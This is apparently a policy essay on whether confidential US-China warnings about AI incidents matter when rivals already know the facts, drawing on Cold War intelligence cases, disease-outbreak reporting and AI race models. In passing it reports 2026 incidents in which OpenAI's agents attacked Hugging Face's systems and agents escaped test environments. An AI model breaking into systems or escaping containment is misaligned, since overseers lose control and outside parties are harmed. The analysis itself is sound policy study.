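Moscow's official statements had never given other states any information about whether it had a biological weapons programme, because it would have denied having one either way. The Soviet Union falsely said it had no biological weapons when it ratified the treaty in 1975, and its treaty declarations in the Gorbachev years were also false. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Soviet officials met twice in July to draft talking points for the foreign minister, Eduard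 Shevardnadze, who told his American counterpart on 1 August, "We have no biological weapons" (Hoffman 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen Western approaches between May 1990 and July 1991, none of them successful.

Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. By then British and American experts had questioned Pasechnik for months and visited some of the sites. In a joint statement that September, reproduced by FAS, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and was dismantling experimental production lines. The West already knew about the programme's past, so the valuable part of the statement was about its future. According to Leitenberg, Russia also promised access to the defence ministry's own facilities, which civilian defectors knew least about. Russian negotiators then let the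 talks fail, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2014. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, adds that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials went back to calling the programme purely defensive.

Of these cases, Biopreparat most resembles a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. A test result inside a laboratory leaves nothing for outsiders to detect, and the same skill at finding software flaws serves both defenders and attackers. AI companies are otherwise very different from Biopreparat. No treaty forbids their work, so they have less reason to deny it, and they earn money by showing what their models can do. Their employees can talk to a journalist without defecting. Biopreparat kept its secrets for most of two decades, while an AI company usually keeps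 a model's abilities secret for a few months.

### A letter that did not reach the radar crew

A true and timely warning can add nothing if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, Black Brant XII, from Norway's northwest coast, and Russian radar operators took it for a possible American missile. Norway's foreign ministry had written to governments in the region beforehand about its scientific launches that January and February. The accounts collected in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* broadly agree that the scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody passed the notice to the radar operators. An aide's briefcase for commanding nuclear forces was activated, the only known time this has happened in any country.

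The US military's European command, EUCOM, says in its history pages that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. That seems too strong, since in one of the collected accounts Russian observers established within minutes that the rocket was heading away from their airspace. Even so, the letter should have made that check unnecessary.

The letter may not have been lost. There had been more than 600 launches from the same site before, and an official may well have registered this notice like all the others without noticing that the rocket would be much larger than any before it. A ministry that receives many notices about minor AI incidents could file a serious one in the same way, unless the sender says plainly that it is different.

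Something similar happened inside the American government in 1949. On 20 September, 17 days after the weather plane brought back its filters, the CIA's analysis office issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Air Force's scientists had already concluded that the bomb existed. Burr attributes the mistake to the analysts' isolation from scientific intelligence. Even though the United States had its own evidence, an official Soviet message might have helped if it had gone to the analysts as well as the president.

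The day after the joint protest of May 1990, the Soviet Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev a memo he had requested on the biological programme. According to Hoffman, it gave a very selective version of events. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme existed, but also finds that military officials habitually lied to him about it. A foreign protest can therefore prompt a leader to question his own officials, though their answers may be no better than before. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 similarly prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

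### How often do governments report first?

Historians study cases like these because something went wrong or the stakes were enormous, but disease outbreaks are common enough to count. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, governments must notify the World Health Organization of outbreaks that meet certain criteria. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* explains that the WHO may also gather information from news outlets and other sources, which it then checks. The WHO published 2,789 outbreak reports between 1996 and 2019.

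Most of the WHO's outbreak investigations have begun with unofficial reports, according to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, and the WHO itself has said that more than 60 percent of first reports come from such sources. If other warnings follow the same pattern, a government's message more often comes after an unofficial report than before it. The 60 percent figure does not measure how much the government's message then adds.

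*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that outbreaks first reported by nongovernmental sources became public an average of 10 days sooner after they began than those first reported by governments, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to too little data, which is plausible but leaves the size of the gap uncertain. They were more confident that governments had become faster, by about 6 percent a year, enough to nearly halve the delay in ten years. Unlike in the invented newspaper example, the press and other unofficial sources seem to report outbreaks sooner than governments do.

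*Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* lists reasons governments are slow to report outbreaks: fear for trade and tourism, clearance through several levels of government, and a tendency toward caution. Official surveillance also depends on hospital cases and laboratory results passing up a hierarchy, and *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* describes it as prone to delays and missed cases. An AI warning would face most of these obstacles, though governments would fear for share prices rather than tourism.

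Officials can supply details that rumours lack. A rumour that people are dying in a certain town may be enough to send investigators there, but doctors need case counts and laboratory findings to plan a response. Officials can also help the receiver weed out false rumours, which the zoonoses study warns can divert resources and bring unwarranted sanctions on countries that can't disprove them.

When the WHO hears a rumour, it can ask the government concerned to verify it, and the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Washington and Beijing have no such right through their channel. The victim or the press will often know about an AI incident first, as Hugging Face did, so a right to ask questions might be more useful than a promise to volunteer information. The outbreak figures leave out every outbreak that nobody reported, and the list of AI incidents in 2026 has the same weakness.

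### Which of these cases does AI resemble?

| Case | How the receiver found out | How long that took | What an official message added, or could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potsdam, 1945 | Spies | Stalin knew years ahead | That the bomb worked and that its use was near |
| First Soviet test, 1949 | Radioactive debris | 5 days to the first sample, 3 weeks to a firm conclusion | Up to 3 weeks' notice, if Washington had believed it |
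| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | About 18 years | Nothing until 1992, then an admission and a promise of access |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radioactive debris | About 2 days | The name of the plant at first, and later part of the cause |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | An official letter, then radar | The letter came first | An explanation of the radar signal, had the operators received it |
| Disease outbreaks | Mostly unofficial reports | Varies widely | Confirmation, case counts and laboratory results |

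An AI incident that harms someone is most like Chernobyl, where Sweden needed Moscow's announcement to learn which plant had exploded. The victim can tell from its logs that something got in, and a skilled investigator may narrow down where it came from, but the victim usually has to learn the reason from the developer. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's announcement to learn which models had attacked it.

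After Chernobyl in April 1986, every country under the radioactive cloud could take its own samples and check its neighbours' results. In July 2026, however, the evidence was in computer logs on the victim's and the attacker's servers, and a Chinese official who doubted their accounts had no independent way to check them. An intruder can also delete or forge logs. An official message about an AI incident could therefore add more than Moscow's did about Chernobyl, but the receiver would find it harder to verify.

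Gorbachev's experience suggests that a government that sends a warning may not know the facts itself. The Soviet state owned the laboratories and employed everyone in them, yet its president still received misleading reports. The US government doesn't own Anthropic or OpenAI, so it could easily deny a rumoured incident in good faith and be wrong.

A government can also undermine its own honest messages. In November 1969 the United States truthfully announced that it was giving up biological weapons. Leitenberg reports that the FBI and the US Army then used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the deception until early 1971. Leitenberg found no sign that it had influenced Soviet decisions. But if an American agency were feeding Chinese intelligence false stories about the abilities of American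 models, the official on the AI channel might not know, and Beijing would have two conflicting American accounts.

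## If the facts are already known, what does an official warning still change?

The redundancy argument's fourth premise is that a message without new facts changes no behaviour. Stalin may be a counterexample, because he seems to have sped up his bomb project after Truman told him less than his spies already had. A warning about a known fact can help a government judge its spies, act jointly with a rival, or discuss a danger without exposing anyone. It can also reach a leader who had ignored the analysts, and show what worries the sender.

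### Which spies to believe

Suppose an agent near an American laboratory reports that the laboratory has a model able to break into hardened networks. Beijing thinks the agent is equally likely to be reliable or a fabricator. A reliable agent would report such a model 80 percent of the time if it exists and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't, while a fabricator would report one half the time in either case. If Beijing had put the chance of such a model at 5 percent, the report mostly makes it doubt the agent. The probability that the agent is reliable falls from 50 percent to 15 percent, while the probability that the model exists rises only from 5 percent to 11 percent.

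Washington then warns of the same model, with the same error rates as in the earlier examples. Beijing's estimate of the probability that the model exists rises to 67 percent, and its estimate of the probability that the agent is sound recovers to 44 percent. When the agent next reports something that Beijing thought 5 percent likely, Beijing will raise its estimate to 10 percent instead of 6. The gain is small, but it applies to everything the agent sends from then on. A warning can also expose a bad source, such as an agent who had insisted that the laboratory had no such model.

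A warning that repeats what an agent has already told Beijing still has a disadvantage for Washington, which the redundancy argument leaves out. Beijing learns little more about the model, but the warning confirms the agent's report and so shows Beijing that the agent is worth paying.

If American counter-intelligence controlled the agent, Washington could exploit this effect by issuing a true official warning to build Beijing's trust in the agent before the agent passed on something false. When judging its agents, a ministry that suspects this should give little weight to confirmations that do Washington no harm and more to those that embarrass an American company.

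### Knowing that the other side knows

The philosopher David Lewis used the idea of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people settle on practices such as driving on the same side of the road. Each driver keeps to the right because others do and because others expect it. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined the idea mathematically and proved that if two people start from the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Governments don't start from the same priors, so exchanging estimates wouldn't force Washington and Beijing to agree on how dangerous a model is, but it would give each a reason to ask what the other had seen.

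In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies and television advertisements during major sporting events work partly because everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching. A test result stolen by spies, by contrast, is most useful while its owner doesn't know about the theft, so it loses some of its value if it becomes common knowledge.

This matters if each government would hold back only when it expected the other to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to racing and each races only if it believes the other will. The invented payoffs below, where higher is better, have this structure.

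| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A government does better by holding back if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose both governments privately know that a certain way of training agents is dangerous, but each thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to stop. Both then carry on. If an official warning, with a proper conversation about it, raised both estimates to 70 percent, both would stop, even though neither had learned anything new about the danger.

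If racing alone has a payoff of 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge of the danger doesn't help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this as a central tenet of the case for racing and then argues against it. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), coming second is so bad that competitors deploy their systems as if the risk didn't exist, however large the shared catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman reach their more hopeful result by assuming that states put survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean, so their model doesn't describe a leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction.

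A confidential message also doesn't create common knowledge by itself. Washington can't be sure that Beijing's leaders have read it until they acknowledge it, and Beijing can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that two players linked by an e-mail system that occasionally loses messages may never dare to act jointly, however many confirmations get through. Real officials cope better than these players, especially in a live conversation or a joint statement. A telephone call would therefore establish common knowledge better than a form sent to a ministry's inbox.

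### Something officials can talk about

A government that learns a fact by spying often can't use it. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but they withheld it. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. It arises when revealing sensitive information would help enforce an international rule but would also let others adapt in ways that harm whoever revealed it.

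President John F. Kennedy accepted that harm in 1962, when he published intelligence on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The disclosure helped him win support at home and cast doubt on Moscow's word abroad. A CIA memo from March 1963 complained that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The agency's director concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

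Suppose Beijing has a report, stolen by an agent, on an American model's ability to break into banks. Asking Washington about the report, or explaining to thousands of bank engineers why they must work through the weekend, would put the agent at risk. Once Washington sends a warning with the same content, Chinese officials can do both and cite the Americans as their source.

That cover applies only to details in the warning. If Washington has mentioned only a break-in ability and a Chinese official asks about the third test run, Washington will know that someone is leaking. Officials who have read both the warning and the stolen report would have to remember which details came from which, so a careful ministry might keep its best-informed people out of the conversation.

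Openness can do damage too. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations of international rules can weaken the rules, because it raises the known rate of violation and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. Frontier AI has hardly any international rules to weaken yet. But if a channel showed that laboratories lose control of their agents every few weeks, a laboratory embarrassed about its own lapses might decide they were normal.

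### Reaching a leader

Bessent discussed the channel in person with a Chinese vice premier. If later warnings follow that route, Chinese leaders could hear from an American cabinet member what their own analysts had written months earlier. American officials would have welcomed a similar warning before DeepSeek's R1 surprised them.

But this route has two risks. The Associated Press reported that the same talks covered a new Board of Trade and which goods might qualify for lower tariffs. A vice premier who hears about a dangerous model during tariff talks may reasonably wonder whether the warning is a bargaining move. A leader may also act on an alarming message before any specialist has read it. Sending warnings to leaders and specialists at the same time would make that less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the suspicion of bargaining.

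### What the sender takes seriously

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. Soviet engineers could presumably have built such devices themselves, but Moscow also learned that Washington was worried enough about unauthorised use to help its main enemy prevent it.

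AI warnings could reveal priorities in the same way. If Washington sent several warnings about break-ins and none about biology, Beijing would learn something about how American officials rank the dangers, even if it had already read about every incident in the newspapers. But it might draw the wrong conclusion, because the pattern could instead reflect what American laboratories chose to tell their government.

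A government that only wants to look responsible can also send warnings. It loses little by talking about shared dangers, so a rival has no reason to take such talk as proof of concern. A warning is better evidence when it hurts the sender, for instance because it concerns an American company's failure and will lower the company's share price. By this test, a warning that repeats old news is weak evidence, since the company has already suffered the embarrassment.

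### What Sputnik shows about attention

The Soviet Union said in August 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, a few days after the United States announced a similar plan. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs printed the frequencies they could use to listen for it. American intelligence agencies expected a launch and thought it could come before the end of the year. An analyst who had put the chance of a launch by then at 80 percent would have gained only 0.3 bits of information when Sputnik went up on 4 October.

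The American reaction was far out of proportion to that figure. Within a year, Congress had created the space agency NASA and voted large sums for science education. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that President Dwight Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority but reversed this after the launch. A launch attempt in December failed, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. By the mid-1960s, NASA was receiving more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

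Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that Sputnik surprised American policymakers. This is compatible with the intelligence forecasts, because a forecast that a launch is likely this year is easy to read and set aside, as many people do with flood forecasts. The satellite itself was impossible to set aside because it was salient, meaning that it seized and held people's attention. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead and knew that the neighbours could hear it too, so it met Chwe's conditions for common knowledge as well as any ceremony.

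Some of the reaction, however, was to new information. In August 1957 Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and many people in the West doubted it. It was hard to keep doubting Soviet rockets after one put the 84-kilogram Sputnik satellite into orbit. The launch therefore confirmed a disputed claim as well as attracting attention, and the two effects are hard to separate.

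AI warnings are more usefully compared with the announcements before Sputnik's launch than with the launch itself. Those announcements were official and accurate and gave ample notice, but they changed very little. The fourth premise of the redundancy argument describes American behaviour rather well up to October 1957. A confidential message between two finance ministries is much more like the Soviet announcement of 1955 than like a satellite transmitting over people's houses. It could become salient if it leaked, or if the model it warned about then caused a disaster. Otherwise, its effect depends on who reads it and what they do next.

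### Would a confirming warning speed up a race?

If a warning doesn't change what Beijing believes, it gives Chinese laboratories no new reason to hurry or to add safeguards. The argument that warnings are redundant therefore counts equally against the fear that a warning would spur a rival on and the hope that it would make a rival more careful.

Two mathematical models show how a change in what rivals know about each other's capabilities could matter. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

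A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. A high µ means skill decides the race, and a low µ means a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. If the leader's safety is s and its lead in capability is Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to it, while accepting defeat is worth (1 − enmity) × s. These are equal when:

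s = Δ / enmity

If the leader takes too many precautions for the size of its lead, the second team has a reason to overtake it. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.2 before this happens, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones don't. A reckless winner is then likely only if every team is weak. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

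| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest state, a result Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. Between bitter enemies, knowing each other's capabilities is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own, and it gets relatively worse as skill becomes more important. When enmity is moderate and skill matters little, knowing each other's capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, as in the fourth row of the table.

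Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped that assumption, because research involves luck. In their model of two states, i and j, the state with the better score, k, is only more likely to win:

P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

Here m is decisiveness, or how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. As m rises, the race usually becomes more dangerous.

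Learning about a rival then leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to abandon their precautions if the gap is narrow. In the main numerical example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. This contradicts the simple lesson that secrecy between rivals is safer, except in a race that a slight lead is nearly certain to decide.

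The authors use the missile race after Sputnik as their example of harm from too little knowledge. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The space race is the opposite example, in which a public demonstration set off a sprint between close rivals. Four or five chosen cases can illustrate a model but hardly test it. The authors also, oddly, count South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons, as a state close to a capable leader.

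### How much of this applies to a confirming warning?

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world where espionage makes secrets impossible as a case of public information. The first three premises of the redundancy argument describe roughly that world. If they hold, any danger that comes from rivals seeing each other clearly is already present, and a warning that only confirms what Beijing knows can't add to it.

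The conclusion changes if Beijing's knowledge is secret. In the public case of both models, each side knows what the other can see and plans accordingly. If Beijing has a stolen test report, Washington still behaves as though Beijing were guessing. An official warning ends that and brings the two sides closer to the public case, without giving Beijing any new facts about the AI model. Under both models, this would be reassuring if the gap were wide and dangerous if it were narrow. In July, Moonshot's K3 trailed the best public American models by only about four months, though it is unclear how short a lead must be to count as narrow.

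Beijing would learn about only one ability of one American AI system from a single warning, and Washington would learn nothing about Chinese systems. Both models compare cases where the two sides are equally well informed, so neither covers a warning that informs only one side.

Both models also leave out much of what an incident warning would be about. They assume that every competitor knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which real laboratories don't. OpenAI's staff let testing continue in June 2026 because they misjudged what their agents could do. A warning that a certain kind of test environment fails to contain agents would correct such a mistake. Even a government determined to win could become more careful, because an escaped agent would damage its own networks too. The models are therefore a better guide to threshold warnings, which reveal how capable a rival is, than to incident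 warnings.

Warnings could also affect enmity, which is fixed in the models. Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. In their two-team model with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, moving from private to public knowledge of capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 33 percent to 42 percent. If the same exchange of information also lowered enmity to about 0.76, the risk would stay at 33 percent, and any larger drop in enmity would reduce it. Nobody knows whether a few telephone calls between finance officials could reduce hostility between two great powers by a quarter, but it seems doubtful if the calls contain nothing new.

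A government that is ahead could also offer to share discoveries, which would be more useful to its rival than a warning. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact gives the country that is behind a reason to hold back, which merely telling it that it is behind does not.

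### What should safety institutes share?

In 2024 the United States, Britain and a group of mostly allied countries linked their AI testing institutes in an international network that did not include China. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the British and American institutes know by whether a leak could speed up the development of more capable AI or harm national security, and by whether the information includes a company's secrets.

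| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and managing risk, software for running tests |
| Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results passed on after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network by default | Test results passed on before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

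A threshold warning about an unreleased model belongs in the bottom row, as does a detailed account of a break-in at a laboratory. Thurnherr would not share either with a network of mostly friendly governments, though a less detailed incident report might be acceptable and trusted allies might receive more in private. By this standard, the US-China channel is meant to carry the material that is hardest to share with anyone.

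EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing models. That exchange would mostly involve the top row, as would an agreed definition of an incident, which the channel still lacks. Writing a definition would reveal no company's secrets, and it would make later warnings easier to interpret because Beijing would know what Washington had promised to report.

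Pistillo and Stix propose that institutes exchange early signs of dangerous capabilities, with tighter security as a capability gets closer to an agreed red line and classification if necessary. This protects a message from outsiders but doesn't protect the sender from the recipient, which is the main worry when the recipient is a rival.

Bucknall and colleagues, who studied cooperation between rivals, warn that it can advance everyone's capabilities, help the weaker side catch up, expose sensitive information, or let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are especially delicate because they draw on security secrets that have nothing to do with AI. The researchers think shared protocols, and ways of verifying what the other side is doing with AI, might be more suitable for cooperation.

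A detailed warning can reveal methods even when its main point is already public. Suppose everyone knows that an American model can take over a hardened network, and Washington sends Beijing the full test record to prove it. The record would include the instructions, tools and number of attempts that produced the result. Thurnherr points out that testers often need special techniques to bring out a dangerous ability, and that these techniques would also help someone misuse a model. A Chinese laboratory whose model had been failing at such attacks might learn from the record that it only needed a better method. Even the result alone can help a competitor if it shows that a neglected line of research is worth pursuing.

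Carnegie and Carson argue that a disclosure without its sensitive details is often not credible, because states have reasons to lie. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, an American attempt to go public without details drew unusual complaints from allies in the Middle East, Germany and Japan. A rival would be harder to convince than those allies.

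Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that receives the details in confidence, checks them, and shares only its conclusion. The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia developed such procedures. The United States had been reluctant to share intelligence with the tribunal, but then provided material that helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling confidential information. Such a body has to earn a reputation for keeping secrets, and it can't stop governments from choosing which secrets to submit. No such body exists between the United States and China, and American laboratories would probably be slow to trust one.

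A warning about hacking may not need to reveal how an AI model found a software flaw. Washington could name the vulnerable software and describe the flaw but leave out the model's instructions and tools. Chinese engineers could then check the flaw on their own machines. Any American agency that had been hoping to use the same flaw against China could no longer count on it.
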